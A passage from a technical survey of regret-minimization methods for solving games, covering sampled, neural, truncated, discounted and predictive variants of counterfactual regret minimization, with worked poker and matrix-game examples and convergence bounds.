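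"A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2001) modifies the rule that starts from the player's last action so that it needs no knowledge of the game. To estimate the conditional regret for not replacing j with k, the player multiplies each payoff from the rounds in which k was played by the ratio x_t(j)/x_t(k), then subtracts the payoffs from the rounds in which j was played. In every round, the player gives a fixed share of the probability to uniform exploration, which keeps the ratio bounded. If every player follows the rule, the joint record approaches the set of correlated ε-equilibria, and ε can be made as small as desired by making exploration rare enough. If exploration instead shrinks slowly over time, the joint record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

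### Sampling the game tree

CFR computes every counterfactual value exactly, which requires a pass through the whole game tree in each round. In 2009, Lanctot and three co-authors introduced *Monte Carlo CFR*, which visits only a random part of the tree and estimates the values. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020), the superhuman poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used versions of it to compute their basic strategies.

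In *external sampling*, the program updates one player at a time. It tries all of that player's actions but samples only one action at each turn of the opponent or chance. The probability of reaching a state h then equals its weight q_t(h) in the counterfactual value, so the program can use the sampled payoffs without reweighting them.

In round 1 of Kuhn poker, where both players mix evenly, player 1's exact regret for calling a bet with a 2 after passing is 1/12. Under external sampling, the program reaches this decision with probability 1/12 against a 1 and 1/12 against a 3. Against a 1, calling wins 2 and folding loses 1, so the even mix earns 1/2 and the sampled regret for calling is 3/2. Against a 3, calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the even mix earns −3/2 and the sampled regret for calling is −1/2. Otherwise the sampled regret is 0. Its average is (3/2 − 1/2)/12 = 1/12, which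 equals the exact regret, but its standard deviation is 0.45, more than five times the average.

Farina and colleagues show how to account for this noise with any regret minimizer and any estimates that are correct on average given the past. Let M be the largest difference that a change of strategy can make to the true utility in one round, and M̃ the largest difference it can make to the estimated utility. The gap between the true and the estimated regret against a fixed strategy x̂ is again a martingale, and it changes by at most M + M̃ per round. With probability at least 1 − δ,

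true regret against x̂ ≤ estimated regret against x̂ + (M + M̃)√(2T ln(1/δ)).

For external sampling, M and M̃ are both at most L. The added term does not depend on the number of information sets or actions. The original analysis of Monte Carlo CFR instead multiplies the whole CFR bound by 1 + √(2/δ), according to the restatement in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018).

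The inequality holds for a strategy x̂ chosen in advance, but the equilibrium gap depends on the best strategy in hindsight, which depends on the random draws. Applying the inequality to all N complete plans at once covers whichever plan turns out to be best, but replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ). Player 1 in Kuhn poker has 27 plans that differ in play, since for each of the three cards the player can bet, pass then fold, or pass then call. With δ = 0.01, the bound on player 1's regret is then about 16L√T, compared with 128L√T from the original analysis.

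*Outcome sampling* takes less computation per iteration because the program follows a single path from the start of the game to the end. The program has to divide the payoff by the probability that the updated player's own actions follow that path. With exploration e at every decision, this probability can be as small as (e/n)^d when the player makes d decisions with n actions each. With e = 0.1, two actions and four decisions, a payoff may have to be multiplied by 160,000. El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, gives the same kind of bound for whole paths.

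Farina and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling the player's actions from a *balanced* strategy, which gives more probability to actions followed by more decisions. The multiplier is then at most the number of the player's action entries in sequence form, which is 6,006 for the largest poker game in their experiments.

They also compared regret matching with two other regret minimizers, given enough computing time for 50 passes through the full tree. Follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge, beat regret matching in four of five games under external sampling, but regret matching did better overall under outcome sampling. The two competing algorithms have a step size, and in most of the games where one of them won, only the best of the four step sizes tried beat regret matching.

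### When a model supplies the regrets

Sampling saves time but not memory. A model that predicts regrets from features of the situation, such as the cards and the bets, can replace the table of stored regrets. The model's errors need not average to zero, and they affect the step of the proof where regret matching makes Blackwell's inner product zero.

Let R̃_t be the model's estimate of R_t. The player uses regret matching on the estimate, so x_{t+1} is proportional to R̃_t⁺. The next regret vector g_{t+1} is then perpendicular to R̃_t⁺, but not necessarily to R_t⁺. Subtracting zero in the form R̃_t⁺ · g_{t+1} gives

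R_t⁺ · g_{t+1} = (R_t⁺ − R̃_t⁺) · g_{t+1} ≤ L E_t,

where E_t is the sum over the actions of the absolute differences between R_t⁺ and R̃_t⁺. The inequality holds because no entry of g_{t+1} is larger than L in size. D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, prove a general version that also covers conditional regrets.

The squared length of R_t⁺ can therefore grow by an extra 2L E_t in each round. Adding up the rounds gives

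external regret ≤ √((n − 1)L²T + 2L(E_1 + … + E_{T−1})).

In *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derive this bound and extend it to CFR by summing it over the information sets. Only errors in the positive parts of the regrets matter, so predicting −5 for an action whose regret is −500 does not increase the bound.

If E_t stays below a constant, the average regret still shrinks at the rate 1/√T. But a model usually predicts average regrets, and a constant error ε in the average means an error of εt in the cumulative regret. The errors then add up to about εT²/2, and the bound on the average regret becomes

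√((n − 1)L²/T + Lε),

which levels off at √(Lε). With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.14. Bringing it down to 0.01 requires an error of 0.00005.

The average regret can actually scale with the square root of the error. Suppose that two actions have equal regrets, that the utility vectors alternate between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and that the model always understates by 0.01 the average regret of the action whose utility is about to be 2. The player always puts slightly too little probability on that action, and both average regrets settle near 0.073, which is about half the bound and more than seven times the error. With an exact table, both would go to zero on the same sequence.

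*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* introduced this approach and reported the levelling off in Leduc poker. A decision tree predicted the regrets from eight features, such as hand strength and pot size. The strategies improved as fast as those of exact CFR, then levelled off, at a lower exploitability for larger trees. The method still did better than merging similar hands before the run. One manually designed merged game gave a strategy sixteen times as exploitable as the one from a decision tree of almost the same size.

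D'Orazio and colleagues varied the error by giving a linear model more or fewer features. Regret matching did better than Hedge when the error was small, but Hedge did better at moderate error levels in Leduc poker and in one of two versions of goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bidding.

### Deep CFR

Brown and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network in *Deep CFR*. In each iteration the program plays through parts of the tree by external sampling and stores the sampled instantaneous regrets in a memory. It then trains a network from scratch to predict their average at each information set. The average works as well as the total because regret matching depends only on the proportions of the regrets. A second network learns the average strategy. In one of their test games, a shortened version of Texas hold'em with over a billion information sets, each network had 98,948 parameters.

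They also used the freedom that Blackwell's strategy leaves when no regret is positive, by having the player choose the action with the highest predicted regret. In their experiments, this coped better with prediction errors than mixing evenly.

Their theorem bounds the long-run average regret by 4|I|√(|A|Lε), where |I| is the number of the player's information sets, |A| is the largest number of actions, and ε is the network's mean squared error minus the smallest achievable value. This formula can't be right, because it scales incorrectly with the payoffs. If payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, every regret becomes 100 times as large, but the formula grows 1,000-fold because L grows 100-fold and ε 10,000-fold. One step of the proof uses the size of the prediction error where it should use the square. Correcting this replaces ε with √ε, so the bound shrinks only with the fourth root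 of ε. The network's quality still determines the limit on long-run regret, but a better network helps less than the theorem suggests.

An error made only once is less serious. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) uses learned regrets only to start regret matching, which then runs on exact regrets. The starting regrets count as V imaginary rounds. If the network's error and any change in the game together put them off by c per round, the error contributes at most cV/(V + T) to the average regret after T further rounds. With V = 1,000 and c = 0.05, this bound falls from 0.05 to 0.005 after 9,000 rounds.

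### How much approximation costs in small games

El Jaafari tested a combination of neural networks and Monte Carlo CFR on Kuhn and Leduc poker, where the exploitability of a strategy can be computed exactly. One network supplied strategies and another drew the sample paths. Safeguards included extra exploration, slowly updated copies of the networks and a training objective that penalizes high variance.

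| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without safeguards | 0.156 | 0.370 |
| Networks with all safeguards | 0.172 | 0.338 |
| Networks with the best selection | 0.063 | 0.239 |

Using all the safeguards at once was worse than using none in Kuhn poker, and only slightly better in Leduc.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0082 in Kuhn poker and 0.0957 in Leduc after 100 iterations of exact CFR. Its measure is half the equilibrium gap, since it gives 0.4583 for two players who always mix evenly in Kuhn poker, where the gap is 11/12. If El Jaafari's figures are also half the gap, the best networks were about eight times as exploitable as exact CFR in Kuhn poker and 2.5 times in Leduc. If they are the whole gap, the ratios are about four and 1.2. Some of the difference comes from sampling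 rather than the networks. Kuhn poker also has only 12 information sets, so the comparison there measures the accuracy lost by using a network in a game small enough for a table.

The type of model matters too. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) replaced the networks in Deep CFR with gradient-boosted decision trees, which sum many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With the same amount of training data, the trees gave less exploitable strategies than the networks in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and a four-card goofspiel. In Leduc, a separate simple model for each betting sequence did better still. But when the training data left out every state with two queens, the separate models' results varied widely from run to run, and Deep CFR failed to learn a coherent strategy.

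## Truncated regrets, alternating turns and weighted averages

Programs that solve large games rarely run CFR as Zinkevich and colleagues published it in 2007. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, introduced CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round, updates the two players in turn rather than together, and gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. In tests on one-card poker with decks of several sizes, CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as ordinary CFR to bring the exploitability, a strategy's loss against a best-responding opponent, below a thousandth of a bet per hand. The speed-up was similar on part of no-limit Texas hold'em. The ordinary CFR in these tests also updated the players in turn, so the speed-up came from the other two changes.

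The proofs for regret matching and CFR assume true regrets, equal weights and simultaneous updates. Each change therefore needs its own argument.

### Resetting negative regrets

*Regret matching+* (RM+) stores a vector Q_t with one entry per action, starting from Q_0 = 0. After each round it adds the instantaneous regret and replaces negative entries with 0:

Q_t = (Q_{t−1} + g_t)⁺.

The player then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to Q_t, or uses a fixed strategy such as the uniform one if every entry is 0.

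Q_t is not the cumulative regret vector R_t, but no entry of it is ever smaller. Replacing a negative number with 0 can only raise it, so in every round Q_t − Q_{t−1} is at least g_t in each entry. Adding this up over rounds s + 1 to t gives

g_{s+1} + … + g_t ≤ Q_t − Q_s, entry by entry.

With s = 0 the left side is R_t, so R_t ≤ Q_t.

The recursion from Blackwell's proof then works with Q_t in place of R_t⁺. The strategy in round t is proportional to Q_{t−1}, so Q_{t−1} · g_t = 0. Replacing negative entries with 0 can't lengthen a vector, and therefore

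|Q_t|² ≤ |Q_{t−1} + g_t|² = |Q_{t−1}|² + |g_t|².

Each |g_t|² is at most (n − 1)L², so after T rounds the length of Q_T is at most L√((n − 1)T). The external regret is at most the largest entry of Q_T, which is at most this length, so RM+ has the same bound as regret matching. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, proved the bound with √n in place of √(n − 1).

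In Kroer's geometric description, truncation moves the stored point without changing its distance from the nonpositive orthant, and makes the origin the nearest point of the orthant. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, show that the bound also holds if the player raises negative entries only part of the way to 0. Regret matching, which leaves negative entries unchanged, and RM+, which raises them to 0, are the two extremes.

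### When a bad action turns good

Suppose the first of two actions earns 1 and the second earns 0 for three rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Both algorithms start from the uniform strategy.

| Round t | Utility vector u_t | Regret matching: probability of second action | R_t | RM+: probability of second action | Q_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1/2 | (1/2, −1/2) | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
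| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1/2, −3/2) | 0 | (1/2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1/2, −5/2) | 0 | (1/2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1/2, −3/2) | 0 | (1/2, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1/2, −1/2) | 2/3 | (0, 4/3) |
| 6 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (0, 4/3) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | 1/2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 4/3) |

Regret matching does not play the second action until that action's regret is no longer negative, which takes as many rounds as the first phase lasted. After a first phase of 1,000 rounds, regret matching would play the wrong action for the next 1,000 rounds, while RM+ would do so for one round, because Q_t stays at (1/2, 0) however long the first phase lasts.

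Regret matching still has low external regret despite this difference. After six rounds it has earned 2.5 and either fixed action would have earned 3, so its regret is only 1/2. RM+ has earned about 4.17 in the same six rounds, more than either fixed action. Under regret matching, a player who has fallen behind the best fixed action can't finish ahead of it. RM+ removes that limit because Q_t can stay positive while the true regrets are negative.

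*Tracking regret* does reflect the difference. It compares the player with sequences of actions that may switch up to k − 1 times. Such a sequence divides the game into k stretches, and the player's regret in each stretch is at most an entry of Q_t − Q_s, which is no more than L√((n − 1)T). The tracking regret of RM+ is therefore at most kL√((n − 1)T). Tammelin and colleagues prove this result with √n in place of √(n − 1) and call RM+ the first algorithm based on regret matching whose tracking regret grows more slowly than T. The tracking regret of regret matching can grow in proportion to T even with a single switch. If the two phases in the example each last T/2 rounds, the player earns (T + 1)/2 less than someone who switches at the right moment. The bound for RM+ gives no useful guarantee once k is of order √T, which is consistent with the earlier result that no player can match the best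 sequence of actions in general.

### Giving later rounds more weight

CFR+ weights round t by t, so in a one-shot game the average strategy is

x̄ = (1·x_1 + 2·x_2 + … + T·x_T) / (T(T + 1)/2).

The early strategies of a run are usually poor, and this average forgets them faster. Since expected utility is linear, the gap identity still holds if each round's regrets get the same weight as its strategies. What remains is to bound g_1 + 2g_2 + … + Tg_T. This sum contains g_t exactly t times, so it can be regrouped by final stretches of the game:

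(g_1 + … + g_T) + (g_2 + … + g_T) + … + g_T.

Under RM+, each of these T brackets is at most Q_T, by the inequality for consecutive rounds. The total is therefore at most T · Q_T, and dividing by T(T + 1)/2 gives a weighted average regret of at most

2L√((n − 1)/T).

This is twice the bound for equal weights. In rock-paper-scissors, two players using RM+ would need 1.28 million rounds to guarantee an equilibrium gap of 0.01 with linear weights, compared with 320,000 with equal weights. Brown and Sandholm prove a similar bound for any weights that never decrease, and it is never lower than the bound for equal weights. They nevertheless found that CFR+ converged faster with weights of t², for which the bound is three times the equal-weight bound instead of twice.

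Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. Its regret from round s + 1 to round T is R_T − R_s, which can be large because entries of R_s can be far below zero. In the example with two phases of m rounds each, the weighted regret for the second action is m² + 1/2 and the total weight is m(2m + 1). As m grows, the weighted average regret tends to 1/2, although the ordinary average regret tends to 0. For m = 3, the weighted average regret is 0.45, against 0.008 under RM+.

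That example depends on the opponent changing at the right moment. When two regret matchers play each other in a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, their equally weighted averages converge to it. The linearly weighted averages then converge to it too, because they have the same limit whenever the equally weighted averages converge, but the general bound no longer applies. Tammelin and colleagues report that linear weights made ordinary CFR slower in practice and CFR+ faster.

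### When the players take turns

With alternating updates, the first player moves from x_t to x_{t+1} after seeing the utilities against y_t, and the second player then responds to x_{t+1} instead of x_t. Let x̄ be the mean of x_2, …, x_{T+1} and ȳ the mean of y_1, …, y_T. As before, b is the most the first player could earn against ȳ, and c is the least the second could concede against x̄. The regrets are now

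first player: Tb − (the sum of x_t · Ay_t),

second player: (the sum of x_{t+1} · Ay_t) − Tc.

With simultaneous updates, the two sums are equal and cancel. Here they differ, and the gap identity becomes

equilibrium gap = (first regret + second regret)/T − (1/T) · the sum of (x_{t+1} − x_t) · Ay_t.

The last sum measures how much the first player's updates improve on the old strategy against the opponent's current strategy. If the updates do worse than the old strategy, the gap can be large even when both regrets are small.

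The original convergence proof for CFR+ omitted this term. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm pointed out the error in an erratum in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018). In a version of their counterexample, two players each choose "in" or "out", and the second pays the first 1 if both choose "in". Both choose "in" on odd rounds and "out" on even rounds.

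The first player earns 1 in every odd round. Always choosing "in" would have earned the same, so the first player has no regret. The second player has no regret either, because whenever the second player is in, the first has just moved out and collects nothing. But both average strategies are half "in" and half "out". Against this average, the first player would earn 1/2 by always choosing "in", while the second player could stay out and lose nothing. The gap is therefore 1/2 however long the game lasts.

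Regret matching and RM+ both permit this sequence, since neither player ever has a positive regret.

Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, repaired the proof. The extra term is harmless if the first player's new strategy never does worse than the old one against the utility vector just seen, that is, if x_{t+1} · u_t ≥ x_t · u_t in every round. They prove that regret matching and RM+ both have this property. A short version of the proof uses the right angle again. Let P_t be R_t⁺ for regret matching and Q_t for RM+. Since P_{t−1} · g_t = 0,

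P_t · g_t = (P_t − P_{t−1}) · g_t.

An entry of P can rise only if the matching entry of g_t is positive, and fall only if it is negative, so the right side is at least 0. The new strategy is proportional to P_t, so x_{t+1} · g_t ≥ 0. This is the required inequality, because g_t is u_t minus the old strategy's expected utility.

The remaining case is P_t = 0. The length of P never decreases, so P_{t−1} was also 0, and keeping the same strategy satisfies the inequality. Burch and colleagues have the player return to the uniform strategy whenever no stored value is positive, which rules out the switching between in and out. Blackwell's strategy lets the player play anything inside the target set, but this freedom can therefore do harm when players take turns.

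For sequential games, Burch and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decisions, the value of each action doesn't depend on the player's own strategy, and the updated mix is at least as good as the old one. Decisions one step earlier then lead to continuations that are at least as good, and so on back to the start. Updating every information set at once therefore can't lower the player's expected utility. With linear weights and alternating updates, the equilibrium gap of CFR+ is at most 2L|I|√(|A|/T), the bound that the faulty proof had claimed. Here |I| counts both players' information sets.

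### How much taking turns can gain

In the corrected identity, the first player's improvements reduce the gap, but the argument sets no minimum on their size, so it shows only that taking turns doesn't worsen the guarantee. *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, *alternating regret*, which compares a fixed action with both x_t and x_{t+1} against the same utility vector u_t. The player chooses x_{t+1} after seeing u_t, so the x_{t+1} part of the regret is easy to make negative. If the players take turns in a zero-sum game, their expected utilities cancel except in the first and last rounds. The equilibrium gap is then the sum of the two alternating regrets divided by 2T, plus a term of order 1/T.

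Hait and colleagues show that Hedge's alternating regret grows no faster than T^(1/3) against any opponent, and that with a fixed learning rate it can grow that fast. Two Hedge players who take turns therefore converge at a rate of T^(−2/3). *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) modifies Hedge so that, for utilities between −1 and 1, the alternating regret is at most 8 ln n for every T. When choosing x_t, the player already knows u_{t−1}, which is half of what x_t will be evaluated against, so the algorithm shifts probability towards actions with high utility in u_{t−1}. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after roughly 1,000 rounds, compared with 320,000 for regret matching with simultaneous updates.

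The result extends beyond zero-sum games. In any two-player game, the players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of ln n/T if the joint record includes both (x_t, y_t) and (x_{t+1}, y_t) for each round. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) obtained the same rate in the same month. Hait and colleagues don't know how to extend the link between alternating regret and equilibrium to games with three or more players.

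None of these results covers regret matching. Hait and colleagues examined a widely used relative of RM+ that also predicts the next utility vector, and found that its alternating regret can grow as fast as √T. Their example has two actions, and its utility vectors alternate between (−1, 0) and (1/2, 0). The second action is better, but the player's strategy approaches it only at a rate of about 1/√T. The algorithm does very well in games when players take turns, so they conclude that any explanation of this performance must use the structure of the game and not just a bound against arbitrary opponents.

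### Solving limit hold'em

CFR+ produced its best-known result before it had a correct proof. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported that they had used it to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. This was the first sizable imperfect-information game played competitively by people to be solved. They also confirmed the common belief that the dealer has a substantial advantage.

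The game has more than 10^14 information sets, or more than 10^13 if hands that differ only in their suits count as one. Tammelin and colleagues report that 4,800 processors ran CFR+ for 68 days, about 900 years of computing on a single processor core. The regrets and average strategies would have filled 262 tebibytes at four bytes a number. Truncation makes many of the stored values exactly 0, and these compress well. Compression, together with rounding and predicting each value from those of similar hands, reduced the total to 10.9 tebibytes.

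The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. A lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish it from an exact equilibrium with high confidence. The error in the convergence proof doesn't affect this figure, which measures the strategy's loss against a best response and doesn't rely on a bound.

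Tammelin and colleagues ran variants of CFR on Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller poker game with about four million information sets, to separate the effects of the changes. RM+ alone improved on ordinary CFR, and adding linear weights improved performance further.

### Discounting old regrets

RM+ resets negative regrets to zero but keeps positive ones indefinitely. Brown and Sandholm show how this can slow convergence, using three actions that always earn 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The uniform strategy in round 1 earns about −333,333, which leaves the first two actions with almost equal regrets of about 333,333 each. Regret matching and RM+ then take 471,407 iterations to reach a strategy that plays only the second action.

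This number arises because, in each round, the positive part of the regret vector changes in a direction perpendicular to itself. Its length therefore stays near 333,333 · √2 ≈ 471,405 while it slowly turns towards the second action. Each step is at most 1 long, and the turn takes about as many rounds as the vector's length.

*Linear CFR* gives round t the weight t in both the regrets and the average strategy. In the example it needs only 970 iterations, because the weights of the first 970 rounds add up to about 471,000. Its bound follows from the result for ranges that vary between rounds, since the method in effect applies regret matching to utility vectors t · u_t with range tL. The weighted regret is therefore at most L√((n − 1)(1² + … + T²)), and dividing by the total weight gives about 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 times the ordinary bound. Plain regret matching thus works with linear weights if they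 are applied to the regrets as well as the average.

*Discounted CFR* (DCFR) separates the weights into three parameters. After iteration t, the program multiplies

- positive cumulative regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1),
- negative cumulative regrets by t^β/(t^β + 1),
- earlier contributions to the average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ.

Linear CFR has all three parameters equal to 1. CFR+ with weights of t² has α = ∞, β = −∞ and γ = 2. Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2, which halves negative regrets in every iteration. For this choice they prove an equilibrium gap of at most

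6L|I|(√|A| + 1/√T)/√T.

The proof depends on the halving, because a regret that is halved in each iteration and decreases by at most L can't fall below −2L. The regret over any final stretch of iterations therefore exceeds the final regret by at most 2L. The argument for weighted averages under RM+ then works with a small correction.

Some programs temporarily skip actions whose regrets are far below zero, which sometimes makes them more than ten times faster. This works less well with CFR+ and with β = 0, because regrets never fall far below zero. Setting β = 1/2 lets the regrets of bad actions keep falling.

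Brown and Sandholm compared the variants on four subgames of no-limit Texas hold'em that Libratus had generated and on a five-card version of Goofspiel. They ran the poker subgames for 32,768 iterations and Goofspiel for 8,192, with alternating updates throughout.

- DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in every game. It usually had two to three times less exploitability, but in Goofspiel the two were almost identical.
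- Linear CFR did best in the two subgames with only $500 in the pot and up to $20,000 left to bet, where a bad action can be very costly. In Goofspiel, which has no such mistakes, it did poorly, and in long runs it fell behind CFR+.
- Linear CFR combined with truncation at zero did worse than either linear CFR or CFR+.
- DCFR with β = −∞, which resets negative regrets to 0, was generally as good as with β = 0. In one subgame, however, the exploitability jumped and took many iterations to recover.

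The recommended α discounts positive regrets gently enough that those from the first round never fade completely, since the discount factors multiply to about 0.11 in the limit. In the example with three actions, DCFR would need roughly 50,000 iterations, which is consistent with linear CFR's advantage in games where mistakes cause large losses.

Truncation and linear weights don't speed up Monte Carlo CFR, which samples the game tree, but Brown and Sandholm found that linear discounting does. They applied a discount after every 10 million visited states and averaged the results of 100 runs. The improvement was largest in a subgame with costly mistakes.

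### The bounds do not explain the speed

The worst-case bounds do not explain why these variants are faster. For Kuhn poker, where L = 4 and the two players have 12 information sets in total, the bounds rank the algorithms in the opposite order to the experiments.

| Algorithm | Negative regrets | Weight of round t in the average | Bound on the equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | kept | 1 | 68/√T |
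| CFR+ | reset to 0 | t | 136/√T |
| DCFR | halved | about t² | 407/√T |

A looser upper bound doesn't make an algorithm slower, but it can't explain a speed-up. Brown and Sandholm report that CFR+ usually converges faster than 1/T in practice, far better than its bound of order 1/√T, but they also give a game with two actions per player in which it converges more slowly than 1/T.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't rely on these bounds. RM+ resembles a method that moves the strategy in the direction of g_t each round, with a step size of one over the sum of the entries of Q_t. The steps are large while the regrets are small and shrink as the regrets accumulate, so the algorithm adjusts its step size to the game. The researchers found that a gradient method with a similar self-adjusting step size performed about as well as the regret matching family.

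In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues published benchmarks of DCFR, predictive CFR+ and two newer algorithms on a three-by-three matrix game, liar's dice, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a four-card Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. They counted how many times each algorithm evaluated the game's payoffs, so that methods doing more work per iteration gained no advantage. No algorithm was best in every game. At high precision most of the others overtook DCFR, whose average strategy stayed slightly ahead only in Leduc poker. Alternating updates generally beat simultaneous ones, though by much less for the two newer algorithms than for predictive CFR+. The paper leaves open what can be proved about the alternating versions.

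## Faster rates and convergence of the current strategy

No algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks faster than 1/√T against every opponent, but two learning players don't give each other the hardest possible sequence of utilities. In a fixed game, a player's utility vector changes only when the other player's strategy changes. If both strategies change slowly, the last utility vector is a good prediction of the next one, and algorithms that use such predictions can shrink the equilibrium gap at a rate of 1/T. Blackwell's proof doesn't give that rate, because each round adds the squared length of its regret vector to the bound, however predictable the vector was.

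### Letting an algorithm choose the half-space

In Blackwell's strategy, the nearest point of the target determines which half-space the player forces. Abernethy and colleagues proved that any no-regret algorithm for *online linear optimization* can make this choice instead. In each round of that problem, the algorithm picks a point w_t from a convex set, then receives a vector g_t and a reward of w_t · g_t. Its regret against a fixed point w is the sum of (w − w_t) · g_t over all rounds. Choosing a mixed strategy before seeing a utility vector is one example.

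Farina (2021), in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*, gives a short proof. For the nonpositive orthant, the algorithm chooses among the vectors with no negative entry. As in Shimkin's scheme, the player forces the half-space w_t · z ≤ 0 by playing w_t divided by the sum of its entries, and g_t is the instantaneous regret that results. Among all vectors of length at most 1 with no negative entry, let w be the one that makes w · R_T largest. Then w · R_T is T times the distance from the average regret vector to the orthant, and

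w · R_T = (the algorithm's regret against w) + (w_1 · g_1 + … + w_T · g_T).

Forcing keeps every term of the last sum at or below 0. The distance is therefore at most the algorithm's regret divided by T.

Conversely, an approachability strategy can solve online linear optimization, as regret matching does for mixed strategies. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, show that both problems are also equivalent to gradient equilibrium, in which a player must make the average gradient of a sequence of losses tend to zero.

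### Regret matching from two standard algorithms

*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* shows what happens when two standard algorithms choose the half-space. *Follow-the-regularized-leader* maximizes the total past reward minus a penalty for long vectors. With a squared penalty and a step size η, it picks the w that maximizes

w · R_t − |w|²/(2η).

The best w is ηR_t⁺. Dividing it by the sum of its entries gives regret matching. *Mirror descent* looks only at the latest reward and penalizes moving away from its previous choice, so it maximizes

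w · g_t − |w − w_t|²/(2η).

Here the best w is (w_t + ηg_t)⁺, which is η times the truncated vector Q_t of regret matching+ (RM+). The two rules therefore differ in the same way as regret matching and RM+, since one keeps the whole record while the other keeps only its current point, which never has a negative entry.

The step size η multiplies every w_t by the same number, so it has no effect on the strategies. Farina (2021), in *Predictive regret matching and regret matching+*, uses this to derive a bound. Against any w of length at most 1, both algorithms have a regret of at most 1/(2η) + η(|g_1|² + … + |g_T|²). Since the play is the same for every η, the bound holds for the best η, which gives

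external regret ≤ √(2(|g_1|² + … + |g_T|²)).

This is √2 times the bound from Blackwell's recursion, so the connection doesn't improve regret matching itself. It is useful because both standard algorithms have predictive versions with better bounds.

### Adding a prediction

A predictive algorithm receives a guess v_t of the next vector g_t before it chooses. It acts as if the guess had already arrived, then updates its record with the true vector. With these versions, the sum in the bound contains |g_t − v_t|² instead of |g_t|², so accurate guesses cost almost nothing. The usual guess is the last regret vector. For mirror descent this gives *predictive regret matching+*:

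x_{t+1} is proportional to (Q_t + g_t)⁺, and then Q_{t+1} = (Q_t + g_{t+1})⁺.

The player counts the latest regret vector twice when choosing a strategy and once in the running total of regrets. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* tested this rule inside CFR on 18 benchmark games. The rule converged much faster than CFR+ and related discounted methods in every game except two poker games, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

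### A game where prediction fails

The bound is small only if the regret vectors settle down, and in some games they don't. Zhang and colleagues use a zero-sum example with three actions per player, in which the row player earns, and the column player loses,

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player plays (1/12, 1/12, 5/6), the column player plays (1/3, 5/12, 1/4), and the value is 1/4. The next table shows the first five rounds of predictive RM+ when both players start with the uniform strategy and update simultaneously.

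| Round | Row player | Column player | Length of row player's Q_t | Length of column player's Q_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 2.45 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | 2.31 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) | 0.79 | 2.18 |
| 5 | (1/2, 5/14, 1/7) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.02 | 5.05 |

The column player's stored vector shrinks in rounds 3 and 4. After round 2 it is (1, 1, 2), and the latest regret vector is (1, 1, 0), so the player mixes evenly in round 3. The row player stays in row 3, as predicted, and the new regret vector is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Its inner product with (1, 1, 2) is −2/3, whereas under ordinary RM+ it would be 0. The column player's gain from the correct prediction reduced the stored regrets.

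Small stored regrets make the player's later strategies unstable, because a new regret vector of a given size changes the proportions of a short vector much more than those of a long one. The row player's stored vector has length only 0.33 after round 3, and two rounds later the probability of row 3 drops from 1 to 1/7. Such jumps make the opponent's next utility vector hard to predict. If they continue, each round adds a fixed amount to the sum in the bound, and the bound is again of order √T. Zhang and colleagues find numerically that predictive RM+ converges no faster than about 1/√T in this game.

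### What a fast rate needs

In 2015 Syrgkanis and colleagues identified a kind of regret bound that leads to faster rates in self-play:

regret ≤ α + β · (the sum of |u_t − u_{t−1}|²) − γ · (the sum of |x_t − x_{t−1}|²).

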